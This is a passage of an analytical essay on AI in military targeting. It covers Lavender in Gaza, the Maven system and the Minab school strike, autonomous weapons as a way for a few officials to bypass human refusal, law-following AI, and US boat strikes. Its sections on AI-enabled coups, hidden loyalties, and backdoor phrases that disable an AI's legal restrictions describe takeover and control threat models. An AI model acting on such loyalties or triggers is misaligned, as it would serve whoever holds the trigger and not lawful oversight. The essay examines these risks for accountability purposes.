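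One source said the army allowed officers to kill up to 15 civilians for each junior suspect, and another said up to 20. B. recalled the limit dropping to five and then rising again. The army several times accepted more than 100 civilian deaths to kill a battalion or brigade commander, and one source said it accepted about 300 in the strike on Ayman Nofal, who led Hamas's Central Gaza Brigade.

The Israeli military rejected this account in a statement that The Guardian published in full as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024). The military called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people whom soldiers may attack. It denied using AI to identify terrorists or to predict who might be one. It said that analysts must verify each target independently, and that commanders assess the expected civilian harm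 for each strike rather than by category.

Some of this is consistent with the officers' account, because a directive can require an independent examination even if officers under pressure spend 20 seconds on it. The denial about prediction is harder to accept. +972 Magazine obtained footage of a 2023 lecture in which the head of an Israeli military AI centre described software that found "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants. The officer said the army ranked the results, set a threshold for attack, and had used the system in Gaza in May 2021, but insisted that people made the final decisions.

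The officers' account has weaknesses too. The 20-second figure comes from one person's description of one stage of the process. Kahn and colleagues, relying on later reporting by *The Washington Post*, think reports that strikes were decided in seconds were probably wrong. The sources also disagree about timing. One said the mass bombing of junior suspects lasted only a week or two, yet the general approval of Lavender's lists reportedly came about two weeks into the war. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, says outsiders cannot fully test the claims without access to the army's systems, but judges that Israel used AI more for speed than for accuracy. Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that four Israeli digital tools relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

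On either version, the person checking the name decided very little. Senior commanders had already decided that junior members were targets, that a list with one wrong name in ten was accurate enough, and how many bystanders could be killed in a strike on a junior suspect. Kahn and colleagues doubt the 20-second figure, but they also attribute the results to the confidence levels that commanders accepted.

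Senior officers did not make every targeting decision. One source described adding about 1,200 people, on their own initiative, to the software that tracked targets to their homes, because the number of attacks had fallen. The source later considered this a serious decision. But superiors had created the demand for targets. B. recalled them shouting for more, and said that when high-scoring names ran out, officers attacked people with lower scores.

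Lowering the threshold also undermines the 90 per cent accuracy figure. A test of several hundred names can measure accuracy to within a few percentage points, but only for the threshold in force when the analysts drew the sample. Lower scores mean weaker matches, so the share of errors on the full list could easily have been higher than 10 per cent. B. remembered the software flagging police officers and civil defence workers when the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly. Even at 90 per cent accuracy, a list of 37,000 would include 3,700 people with no real link to the armed groups, though the army did not necessarily attack everyone on it.

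### Maven and the school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Frankel (2026), in *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago*, called it the deadliest reported strike of the war.

The United States had planned its attack with the Maven Smart System, Palantir software named after Project Maven. It combines more than 150 kinds of data for commanders. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) reported that it also classifies targets and recommends weapons, and that a language model inside it, Anthropic's Claude, ranks targets and drafts a legal justification for each strike. Before the Iran war, according to Kahn and colleagues,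 20 people in one Army corps had used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 Iraq war. A smaller cell also has fewer people who might notice something wrong.

The fullest account of what went wrong at Minab is the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which relies on anonymous officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation. The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. By about 2017 it had been walled off from the base and had its own entrances, and a satellite image from 2018 shows painted walls and a football pitch. In 2019 an American analyst recorded changes at the site in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the school as a military facility in 2026.

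Staff at Central Command, the American headquarters for the Middle East, entered the site into Maven along with other possible targets, and it came out as a recommended target for the first day. The administration wanted an overwhelming opening assault, which left less time to finalise targets. Maven cut work on target lists from hours to several minutes. Some staff expected the software to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, though the officials could not explain why.

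Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had also cut the teams that might have caught the mistake. The Pentagon's teams for reducing civilian harm had shrunk by about 90 per cent, and Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one. Nobody from those teams reviewed the school. Such reviews were routine but not compulsory, and commanders had decided not to involve the team in planning. It is uncertain whether the team would have spotted the school, though mapping nearby civilian life was part of its job.

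The outdated record and the use of Maven in planning are now fairly well established, but it is less clear how much the AI contributed. Palantir denied responsibility for the underlying data or for finding its flaws, and said there was no evidence that its software was at fault. Former military officials quoted by Military Times blamed humans rather than AI. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that people kept the final authority over what to attack and when (The New Indian Express, *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*). The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision at Minab (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026). He is probably right, but that person may have relied on the outdated record, which would be consistent with everything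 the investigators described.

The staff expected Maven to flag bad data, so when it raised no alarm, nobody checked. This looks like automation bias in its omission form. The West Point experiment could not measure this kind of error, so the cadets' good results offer little reassurance about it. Better image recognition might not have helped, since the site was already labelled as military when it reached Maven.

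More than 120 Democrats in the House of Representatives asked the Pentagon in March whether a human had verified the target. The investigation has been nearly complete for months, according to the officials, but the Pentagon has not released it, so the public does not know how long anybody spent on the school's file. A United Nations fact-finding mission found in September that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target and that the failure "went beyond negligence". It also found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*.

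### How much time a reviewer has

American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war. One person reviewing them all in that time, without sleeping, would have had about 86 seconds for each. Several people dividing the list would have had proportionally more time for each target. Checking Lavender's 37,000 names at 20 seconds each would take 740,000 seconds, or about 206 hours.

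| Reviewers sharing the work | Time for each of 1,000 targets in 24 hours | Time each reviewer needs for a share of 37,000 names at 20 seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86 seconds | 206 hours |
| 10 | 14 minutes | 21 hours |
| 50 | 72 minutes | 4 hours |
| 100 | 2 hours 24 minutes | 2 hours |

The table's figures are for reviewers who each work 24 hours a day. With eight-hour shifts, an army needs three times as many people to get the same result.

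The 86 seconds is the pace of the strikes, and nobody has shown that it was also the time spent reviewing each target. Planners prepared many of the targets before the war. Ten people working eight hours a day for the five days before the attack could have spent 24 minutes on each of 1,000 targets. That might have been enough for someone with a recent satellite picture to notice a football pitch, or to find the school's website, as Reuters later did.

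Extra reviewers help only at the stages where people can divide the work. If one commander must approve every strike, that commander still has 86 seconds for each target at this pace, however many analysts have worked on the files. In practice the commander must trust the staff or approve the targets in batches. Moving approval up to a more senior official therefore tends to shorten the final check.

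The army seems to have chosen to keep its checks of Lavender's names short. At 20 seconds each, one officer could check all 37,000 names in about 26 eight-hour shifts. At an hour each, the checks would take 37,000 hours, which 100 analysts could finish in about 46 working days and 500 analysts in just over nine. That is a lot of staff time, but not obviously beyond a large army. An intelligence officer who defended the system told +972 Magazine that a junior militant was not worth the manpower, and that the army accepted the risk of killing civilians by mistake.

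### Refusing and confirming

More time would have made little difference to B., whose task was to listen for a male voice. With an hour for each name, B. could have been more certain that the target was a man, but the army had told its officers to treat Lavender's output almost as an order, so B.'s review only confirmed it. To be able to refuse a target, a reviewer needs some way to learn that the recommendation is wrong, and a refusal must keep the target off the list until somebody answers the objection.

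The American analyst who noticed the changes at Minab in 2019 saw what the later approvers missed, but could only leave a note in a system that the targeting staff did not use. Some of those approvers presumably had the power to remove the school from the list but did not know about the changes. In the drone experiment, participants were completely free to ignore the robot but usually deferred to it, because they had nothing to weigh against its assessment.

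Refusals can also cause harm. A reviewer who rejects sound recommendations may let a real attacker go, and a Patriot crew that always waited for a second source would sometimes lose the battery. The argument for delay is much stronger when the target is a fixed building on a prewar list, or a junior suspect asleep at home, than when it is a missile a minute away. The accounts from Gaza and Iran do not include figures on how often approvers reject targets and why, which would show what kind of reviewer an army has.

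The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) similarly concludes from Gaza that a flexible standard of human judgment can turn into nominal oversight when operators face too many machine-made targets. In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026), Davidovic thinks AI agents will make this worse even when there is plenty of time. These programs are built on language models and plan their own steps towards a goal. Suppose a drone shows four vehicles, a patrol reports a small convoy and an intercepted message mentions fuel for a different number of trucks. An older system might display whichever report has the highest confidence score. An agent could treat the mismatch as significant, send another sensor to look and present the commander with a conclusion. The commander would then be approving the agent's interpretation, based partly on evidence the agent chose to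 collect.

Davidovic concludes that such agents are incompatible with context-appropriate human judgement and control when armies use them to combine intelligence or manage battles in which people may die. She accepts that it is unclear how far armed forces have gone in using them this way, though the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 promised agents for everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Commanders have always relied on other people's interpretations, and a general in 2003 did not watch the raw video either, but that general could question the analysts, and any of them could have spoken up.

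Software can also look for reasons not to strike a target. No human approver found the 2019 note about Minab, but an agent that searched both American databases might have. After the strike, according to a person familiar with the work, Palantir added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target for reasons to disqualify it, and it has already caught some anomalies. This is probably an improvement, but some staff expected Maven to catch stale data even before it had such a function, and they may check even less now.

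## From 2025: the argument that autonomous weapons let a few people use force alone

Much of what is known about Lavender and Minab came from people inside who talked to reporters. Software would not have called a journalist. That difference is part of a broader argument about automated force, which Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar set out in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). (Forethought is a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI.) It goes roughly like this:

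1. Leaders have needed many people to carry out violence for them.
2. Those people can refuse, delay or leak.
3. Automated forces need fewer of them.
4. So automation weakens one check on unlawful orders.

Forethought is mainly worried about coups. A leader might acquire AI soldiers and officials that obey only one person, AI systems with hidden loyalties, or sole access to AI much stronger than anyone else's. Forethought concedes that all of this would take AI far more capable than anything available in April 2025. Models have improved greatly since then, though an automated army would also need a large number of robots.

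Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made a similar argument in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He wrote that autocrats need humans to carry out their orders, and that there are often limits to how cruel those humans will be. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports that his main fear about autonomous weapons is too few "fingers on the button", so that a handful of people could operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. Amodei thinks democracies need these weapons for defence, so he doesn't want to ban them. He wants oversight, perhaps by branches of government other than the executive.

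The argument could apply to strikes on named targets long before it applies to coups, because killing one person takes far less force than overthrowing a government. A minister who wants a witness dead needs only one drone that can recognise the witness.

### Whether leaders have needed many people

Coups need people, but not always many. Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, and notes that a few battalions, usually several hundred soldiers each, have sometimes been enough when they could keep other forces from intervening. The need for human help did not prevent these coups, though it may have prevented many others.

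The premise is even weaker for a single murder, because a minister has always been able to hire a gunman. But a gunman abroad may get caught and talk, and nobody would mistake the killing for an act of war. A drone strike on a supposed terrorist looks like government business, but until now it has required a large official staff. Only a few people approved names for the CIA's first list, but many more wrote the files, watched the targets and flew the aircraft.

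### Refusal and obedience

Soldiers have a legal duty to refuse plainly unlawful orders. In 2024 Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting in a Supreme Court case on presidential immunity, imagined a president ordering SEAL Team Six, a Navy special forces unit, to assassinate a political rival. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, point out that the president might be immune but the SEALs would not be, and that their fear of prosecution is a real check on the president. An autonomous weapon would remove that check because a machine cannot be imprisoned.

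Soldiers do not always refuse illegal orders. On 29 October 1956 an Israeli border police commander ordered his men to shoot Arab villagers who broke a curfew, although many were out at work and had not heard about it. Officers in several villages held their fire. A platoon in Kafr Qasim obeyed and killed nearly fifty people. An Israeli military court later convicted eight men, and held that soldiers must disobey an order when its illegality is as visible as a black flag flying above it.

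At My Lai in March 1968, American soldiers killed hundreds of Vietnamese villagers. Some men in the company refused to shoot. A helicopter pilot, Hugh Thompson, landed between the soldiers and a group of fleeing villagers, told his crew to fire on the Americans if they attacked, and got the villagers out. The army kept the massacre quiet for more than a year, until Ron Ridenhour, a veteran who had heard about it from men who were there, wrote to Congress. A court-martial convicted only one man, Lieutenant William Calley.

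Refusals sometimes change only who does the killing. In September 2003, a year after the strike on Salah Shehadeh, 27 Israeli air force pilots signed a letter refusing to attack populated areas in the Palestinian territories. The air force still had other pilots, and in March 2004 it killed Ahmed Yassin, the founder of Hamas. In Beijing in 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Tiananmen Square. He went to prison, and the army cleared the square under other commanders. But in Moscow in 1991, officers of the KGB's Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days.

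Refusal seems to work best when the order is obviously criminal and the people refusing are hard to replace. Neither is true of a drone crew sent to kill the minister's witness. They see a man in a street and a file that lists him as a terrorist, so they have no reason to refuse. If one of them did, another crew could take over.

Leaks may protect such a man, or at least the next one, better than refusals do. Daniel Hale, a former Air Force intelligence analyst, gave a reporter secret documents about American drone strikes and the kill lists behind them. In 2021 a judge sentenced him to 45 months in prison. Few people will accept going to prison for a leak, which is a reason to want many people in a position to consider leaking.

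These cases can't show how strong the check is overall. When leaders decide against giving an order because they expect soldiers to refuse, that leaves no record, and neither do most cases in which soldiers quietly obey.

### How many people a drone strike takes

An unmanned aircraft needs many people to support it. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Apples and Oranges* puts the number at about 170 for one combat air patrol, which keeps one Predator or Reaper drone over an area around the clock. In 2012 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that a Predator patrol needed 76 people for maintenance and 52 to go through the video and other data, according to Time's *Manning Unmanned Systems*. Pilots and sensor operators made up less than 15 per cent of the total.

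Other counts differ. The Federation of American Scientists' *Greater Autonomy for Unmanned Military Systems Urged* quotes a figure from the same period of 19 analysts per patrol, which presumably covers a narrower group. The Guardian's *Staffing to operate a drone patrol of a single area* (2015) lists 14 pilots, 14 sensor operators, a full-motion video crew of 30, and 12 people working on signals intelligence.

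Many of these people see at least part of the strike. While the crew flies, imagery analysts elsewhere watch the live video. Air Force Reserve Command describes them zooming in to distinguish a woman holding a child from a man holding a gun. The Guardian reports that the crew is also in constant contact with commanders and lawyers.

The last column of the table is an estimate for a system in which software identifies the target, flies the aircraft and screens the strike for legality, while one human supervisor is always on duty. Staffing that post around the clock takes about five people.

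| Work | Crewed Predator patrol, about 2012 | Automated patrol (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Flying and operating sensors | At most 25 | 0 |
| Analysing video and other data | 52 | 0 |
| Command, coordination, legal advice and other work | About 17 (the remainder) | 5 |
| Maintenance | 76 | 76 |
| Total | About 170 | About 81 |

The total falls by only about half because mechanics still have to fix the aircraft, but they don't know whom it will kill. Without them, the number of people who might know something about the target drops from about 94 to 5, or from about 19 to one on any one shift. The real figures for a crewed strike are probably somewhat different, since launch crews see little of the target, and the 170 may not include the operations centres where some of the lawyers and commanders work.

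So the common reply that drones still need large staffs answers the worry about coups better than the worry about single killings. Clausen reported in *Piecing the puzzle together, RPAs provide crucial combat air patrol capabilities* that the Air Force was flying 60 patrols a day, using people from more than 30 career fields. Even after automation, 60 patrols at 76 maintainers each would need about 4,600 people. Those maintainers could ground the fleet if they understood that the president was using it to seize power, but they would have no such warning if only one of the 60 flights was used for a killing.

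Automation has created work as well as removing it. The Defense Science Board found that autonomous systems were often brittle in new situations, and that the usual response had been to add staff. Analysts were in particularly short supply, and the government could not hire enough of them. The Federation of American Scientists quotes figures showing that new wide-area sensors would have needed up to 2,000 analysts per patrol.

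That shortage was a strong reason to automate the analysis, and software such as Maven now does much more of it. The first jobs to disappear may well be those of the people who could tell that something was wrong.

### Whether fewer people means a weaker check

If each person who knows about a strike has a 5 per cent chance of objecting, and each decides independently, the chance that at least one of 19 people objects is 1 − 0.95<sup>19</sup>, or about 62 per cent. With only one person, it is 5 per cent. The 5 per cent figure is invented, but the drop is steep for any small chance of objecting.

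The weak point is the assumption that people decide separately. Nineteen people who have all read the same false file, and who trust the agency that wrote it, may well stay silent together, as the staff who relied on the outdated Minab record seem to have done. In that case they are little better as a check than one person. Whether anybody has their own source of information matters more than the headcount. An analyst who has watched the witness for a week and seen him go to a prosecutor's office might be a better check than the other 18.

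This makes the argument narrower than Forethought's version, but I think it still holds. Cutting staff who only confirm what they are told does little harm, but cutting the people who look at raw evidence, or moving their work into software that the official controls, does a lot.

### When the human in the loop gives the order

Armed forces usually answer worries about automation by promising that a person will still decide on each strike. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Keeping the Human Involved* reported that Colonel Brandon Baker, who directed the Air Force's work on remotely piloted aircraft capabilities, expected one pilot to command a fleet of small drones. The drones would mostly run themselves, but a human would still decide on airstrikes.

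If that human is a pilot who received the target from somebody else, at least two people are involved, and the pilot can refuse. But if the software lets the minister select the witness and approve the strike from a desk, the minister is the human in the loop, and the promise is kept even though nobody else could refuse.

Forethought suggests two ways to keep other people involved. Junior officers could each command a small group of weapons, so a general could use many of them only through those officers. Or large groups of weapons could act only after several people had approved the order, perhaps with a court able to veto it. Both would make a coup harder. But the rules are aimed at large groups of weapons, and a single drone sent to kill one man might fall below any threshold. The approvers would also need protection from the minister, who might otherwise replace them with people who would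 agree.

### Civilian control and better records

A defender of automation could reply that soldiers are supposed to obey. Under civilian control of the military, an elected government decides when to use force, and officers carry out its lawful orders even when they think them foolish. If soldiers can refuse orders, they can also defy the government that voters elected. In April 1961, retired French generals seized Algiers to stop President Charles de Gaulle from giving up Algeria. They failed partly because conscripts refused to follow them, so in that case refusal protected the elected government.

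A machine that obeys whoever commands it would have been as useful to the generals who rebelled in Algiers in 1961 as to de Gaulle in Paris. The reply is right about lawful orders, but soldiers already have a duty to refuse clearly unlawful ones, and it is difficult to build a weapon that can distinguish lawful orders from unlawful ones.

Machines might also leave better records. Software can log every input, file change and approval, while people forget, lie and have important conversations that nobody records. The commission on the Shehadeh strike wanted officials to transcribe their discussions for this reason. Forethought recommends logging how people use powerful AI and reviewing the logs for misuse, since some abuses can only be seen across many sessions.

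A log is useful to reviewers only if they can see it. British ministers had papers on the killing of Reyaad Khan but withheld them from the parliamentary committee. A log also may not show a motive. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan imagine AI agents at the tax authority that single out the government's opponents for audits without leaving any record of a conscious decision to do so. Still, a complete log that the official could not edit or withhold would be better evidence than most investigators of strikes on named people have had.

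### Building machines that refuse

The most ambitious reply is to give machines the soldier's duty to refuse illegal orders. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose that AI agents in government should be loyal to the people they work for, but only within the law. An agent would also refuse to carry out a legal order by illegal means. The paper uses the term "AI henchmen" for the alternative, agents that break the law whenever it helps their boss.

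Older proposals of this kind needed programmers to translate the law into code, which works badly for words like "excessive". Language models can read the law as written. Legal duties currently fall on people and organisations, not on software, so O'Keefe and colleagues would also change the law to make AI agents "legal actors" that have duties without the full rights of a person.

O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan's case for building AI agents to obey the law, rather than relying on punishment afterwards, is especially strong for named-target strikes. AI agents would lack even the limited fear of prosecution and lawsuits that human officials have, and the courts had already left the al-Aulaqi and Khan families without a remedy against humans. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan suggest Congress could refuse to fund government AI agents until tests had shown they follow the law. They are most insistent about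 domestic policing, prosecution, surveillance and prisons, though the longer article also covers the military and intelligence agencies.

O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that they have not settled the hard question of who decides what is lawful. They consider letting the machine use its own judgement, but an armed drone might then reach strange conclusions about the Constitution and act on them.

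They find it more appealing for the machine to predict what a court would decide, but they acknowledge that many of the rules that bind the executive are unlikely to come before a court. American suits over drone strikes show the problem. A machine given the cases on al-Aulaqi and the bin Ali Jaber family would correctly predict that a judge would dismiss the claim without deciding whether the strike was legal, so it would have no basis in that prediction for deciding whether to fire.

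The machine could instead follow the government's lawyers. The president can issue interpretations of the law that bind the executive branch, usually through the Justice Department, and O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether a law requiring machines to disregard some of these interpretations would intrude on that power. If the machines must accept them, the protection is weak. A law-following drone that relied on the department's 2011 white paper could have carried out the strikes the paper was written to justify.

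Giving judges the final say also concentrates power, since a single judge's ruling might change how every government machine behaves. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest sending such disputes to a panel of judges chosen at random from around the country. That might work for general rules and listing decisions, but it would be too slow when a target is about to drive away.

The law of war adds another difficulty. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, note that proportionality is hard to calculate and that states often regard direct participation in hostilities as largely undefinable. A weapon with loose standards would kill civilians, while one with overly strict standards might fail to fire on a lawful target and get soldiers on its own side killed. Commanders would then have a good reason to disable those standards.

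Even with perfect legal knowledge, the machine would need the facts. If it has only the minister's file, and that file contains a claim that the witness runs a bomb-making cell, the strike looks lawful. A machine with access to court records and old surveillance might detect what a tired pilot would miss, but the minister's staff would probably decide what it could search. The machine would still allow a strike on a lawful target chosen out of a grudge.

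Some developers want their models to consider more than the law. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, the company asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate seizures of power have required. Claude should refuse to help with them, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, even if the request comes from Anthropic. It should consider whether the process is fair, whether anyone can hold the people in power to account, and whether they are acting openly.

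A secret strike on a corruption witness would do badly on all of those questions, but so would many lawful military operations that are kept secret for good reasons. A company's idea of legitimacy also has less authority than a statute. A commentary in Lawfare raised the question of where a company gets the power to issue such a "constitution". Governments may also reject a supplier's limits, as the Pentagon's contract dispute with Anthropic suggests.

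The restrictions would also have to be reliable. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan ask how anyone could be sure that an AI agent follows the law when nobody is watching, or that it has no backdoor that lets a user switch off the restrictions with a secret phrase. Forethought adds that an official could use AI to write a legal justification that the weapon would accept.

Copies of the same software would also tend to make the same choice. At Kafr Qasim and in the neighbouring villages, officers given the same order made different choices, which saved lives. A fleet running one model might refuse a criminal order everywhere, which no human army has ever done, or it might obey everywhere. An official who found wording that got one drone to obey could use it on all of them.

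## From September 2025: boat strikes ordered from the top and the state of internal checks

Human soldiers can refuse criminal orders, but a recent American campaign suggests they might not do so if government lawyers have already approved the orders. Since September 2025 the United States military has been blowing up boats that it accuses of smuggling drugs in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific, in a campaign it calls Operation Southern Spear. People picked the boats, approved the strikes and watched them on video, so the campaign is not evidence about autonomous weapons. The dispute is over whether the officials who gave the orders had the authority to kill the people on board.

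### The strikes of 2 September

On 25 July 2025 President Trump signed a directive that let the Defense Department use force against foreign criminal groups on the government's terrorist list. On 5 August Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an "execute order" for strikes on suspected drug boats. Both dates come from *Opinion & Order* (Engelmayer, 2026), a federal court ruling in a suit over the campaign's legal basis.

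The first target was a speedboat from Venezuela with 11 people aboard. On 2 September the military attacked it with an aircraft painted like a civilian plane, as CBS News' *U.S. military blows up alleged drug-smuggling boat in Caribbean Sea* reported. The first strike killed nine people. Two men were clinging to the wreckage when a second strike killed them, according to Associated Press' *Pentagon watchdog to evaluate US military’s boat strikes in Latin America* (2026).

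Hegseth said he had wanted to "own that responsibility" for the first couple of strikes and make the call himself (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). He told a cabinet meeting that he watched the first strike live and then left for another meeting (Michigan Public, 2025). Admiral Frank Bradley, who then led the Joint Special Operations Command, ordered the second strike. The White House said Hegseth had authorised Bradley to conduct the strikes, but Forrester (2025) noted in *White House says Adm. Bradley gave order on second strike* that its account conflicted with what Trump had said a day earlier.

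Members of Congress who heard Bradley in a closed briefing gave different accounts of Hegseth's order. In Local 10's *Navy admiral says Hegseth didn’t issue ‘kill’ order before secondary attack* (2025), Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, says Hegseth gave no kill order before the second strike. Representative Adam Smith, a Democrat, summarises the original order as "Destroy the drugs, kill the 11 people on the boat." Both could be right, since Hegseth would not have needed to give another order about the survivors if the first already covered everyone aboard.

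The law of war forbids attacks on shipwrecked people who are no longer fighting. At a hearing in April 2026, Representative Bill Keating reminded Hegseth that the Pentagon's manual lists an order to kill them as an example of an illegal order (Mediaite, *Dem Flays Trump War Chief Hegseth Over ‘War Crime’ Strikes*). The White House said the second strike was self-defence, meant to ensure the boat was destroyed. The Pentagon and several Republicans said the men may still have been in the fight, and a source told CBS News that they were trying to climb back onto the boat. That is hard to accept as a sign of hostility, since anyone in the water would try to climb onto whatever was still afloat. Just Security's *The Law on Targeting Shipwrecked Drug Traffickers* concludes that the justification fails even if the United States was at war with the smugglers.

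### Targets without names

Hegseth's execute order reportedly did not require the military to identify any individual before an attack, whereas the kill lists of the 2000s and 2010s at least started with a named person and a file on them.

Pentagon officials told Congress that they had to show only that the people aboard a boat had a connection to a designated group, even if it was "as much as three hops away" from a known member. The quotation appears in *The U.S. Military Targets and Destroys Alleged Narcotics Trafficking Vessels* (2026), a case report published for the American Society of International Law. If a hop is one link in a chain of contacts and everyone has 50 contacts, three hops from a single member could reach more than 127,000 people. Contacts overlap, so the real number would be much smaller, but the group could still include the member's cousins, mechanics and fish buyers.

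Southern Command, the American military headquarters for most of Latin America, usually says that intelligence tied a boat to trafficking or to a known smuggling route. It has not published that intelligence, and some of what has emerged raises doubts about its claims. According to Keating, American forces hit an Ecuadorian fishing boat twice in March 2026, held the crew for days, and then released them because there was no evidence of trafficking. Turse (2026) reports in *Top Pentagon Official Admits Boat Strike May Have Killed Victims* that a top Pentagon official admitted one strike may have killed victims of human trafficking. Critics quoted in The Straits Times' *Pentagon’s internal watchdog to probe US attacks on boats in the Caribbean* point out that some survivors were allowed to go home, which would be unusual if they were enemy fighters.

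Under rules like these, the minister in the earlier example would only need to find out which boat the witness was taking to target him, and would not have to put his name in a file.

By 30 November 2026 the campaign had killed at least 246 people, according to CBS News. Death counts differ somewhat between outlets, perhaps because they treat people missing at sea differently. In May 2026, Military Times' *Pentagon watchdog evaluating US military's strikes on alleged drug boats* reported at least 182 deaths and the Associated Press at least 193. The pace of strikes has dropped. The military had disclosed 64 by mid-June, and Common Dreams' *Federal Judge Rejects Trump's Rationale for Hiding Memo* put the total at 70 by the end of September, with a few since. The administration says it has shut down the sea routes, which would explain the drop, but smugglers may also have found other ways to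 move their cargo.

### Armed conflict or crime

The administration set out most of its legal argument in notices to Congress. It says the cartels are armed groups whose drugs have killed tens of thousands of Americans, and it treats this trafficking as an armed attack on the United States. It concludes that the country is in an armed conflict with the cartels and that the military may kill smugglers as "unlawful combatants" without first trying to arrest them. It also says the president can order this as commander in chief, without a vote in Congress.

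The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions the executive branch generally treats as binding, backed the campaign in a classified memo. Two sources told The Intercept (2025) that the memo treats the drugs themselves as lawful military targets because they generate revenue for the cartels. The United States already counted objects that sustain a war effort as military objectives, so treating the cargo as a target only stretches that view.

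Applying the same reasoning to people is a much bigger step. In a later memo on the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, the office mentioned the boat strikes and described "assisting in war-sustaining activities" as a way of taking a direct part in hostilities. Just Security's *The OLC Maduro Memorandum* rejects this. Under the office's reading, a worker who pumps oil for a country at war could also be a target. That reading also fits badly with the Red Cross's example of the thief who steals weapons to sell them, because committing a crime for money, such as moving cocaine, doesn't make someone a fighter.

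Most outside lawyers reject the argument because they do not accept that there is an armed conflict. An armed conflict with a non-state group requires an organised armed opponent and fighting of some intensity. American intelligence agencies concluded in April 2025 that Tren de Aragua, one of the designated groups, was decentralised and worked in loose local cells. Selling drugs does enormous harm, but it is not a use of military force. Without an armed conflict, the stricter rules of human rights law apply. Just Security argues that nobody could lawfully target the drugs, the boats or the crews under either human rights law or the law of armed conflict.

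The United States also had an obvious alternative, since the Coast Guard had long stopped such boats and detained their crews. According to the society's case report, drug seizures were at a record pace in 2025. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that intercepting boats didn't work and that blowing them up would. He may be right that the strikes would deter smugglers, but that would not make them lawful.

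The critics have a much stronger case, based on public information. The administration told the United Nations Security Council that the cartels have extensive paramilitary capabilities, and some certainly do. But the cartels have mostly used these capabilities against each other and governments in the region, not in sustained fighting with the United States.

The administration has taken a different position on the War Powers Resolution, a 1973 law that generally requires a president to end hostilities after 60 days unless Congress approves them. As the deadline approached, officials told Congress that the strikes were not "hostilities". The word can mean different things in the two bodies of law, so the positions do not strictly contradict each other. But together they let a president kill as if at war without the approval from Congress that a long war would require.

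Even if one accepts the legal theory, the strikes may not fit it. Senator Tim Kaine, who read the files on the first 46 or so strikes, told a hearing in April 2026 that he saw a "profound mismatch" between the strikes and the assumptions in the legal opinion. According to Common Dreams, he has also said that officials briefing Congress did not list the presence of drugs among the targeting criteria. If he and The Intercept's sources are both right, the military can sink a boat without establishing that it carries the drugs that supposedly make it a target.

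### What a military lawyer can stop

Turse (2025) reported in *U.S. Military Killed Boat Strike Survivors for Not Surrendering Correctly* that Bradley sought advice from his command's top lawyer, Colonel Cara Hamaguchi, before ordering the second strike on 2 September. Commanders are meant to seek such advice. The legal adviser checks a proposed attack against the law and the rules of engagement but cannot forbid it.

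A legal adviser who thinks a strike is illegal can still put the objection in writing or take it to a lawyer at a higher headquarters. A commander who goes ahead anyway will find it hard to claim ignorance at a court-martial, so a clear "no" from the adviser may in practice be close to a veto.

O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan had counted on soldiers' fear of prosecution to restrain a president. The boat memo removed much of that fear, because the Justice Department, which might prosecute them, had already called the order lawful. Three officials told The Intercept that the department wrote the memo to shield service members up and down the chain of command from prosecution, while senior military and civilian lawyers were questioning the plan. A later administration could withdraw the opinion, but anyone who had relied on it would still have a strong defence.

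The memo also took precedence over the opinions of the military's own lawyers. A February 2025 executive order made the president's and the attorney general's opinions on the law binding on everyone in the executive branch. Once the president had decided that there was an armed conflict, a military lawyer could still object that a particular strike was disproportionate, but could not officially advise that there was no armed conflict. The campaign's main lesson about senior authority seems to be that the checks below the president remained in place but had to accept his decision on the most important question, whether there was an armed conflict at all.

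Latin Times' *Pentagon Watchdog Opens Probe Into U.S. 'Narco Boat' Strikes* cites a CNN report that the senior military lawyer overseeing the operations disagreed with the legal case for them. The society's case report cites accounts that officials "steamrolled or sidestepped" those who raised doubts. Admiral Alvin Holsey, the head of Southern Command, announced his departure in October 2025 after only a year in the job, and the strikes continued after he left. Anonymous officials said he had raised concerns about the strikes, but the Pentagon denied this.

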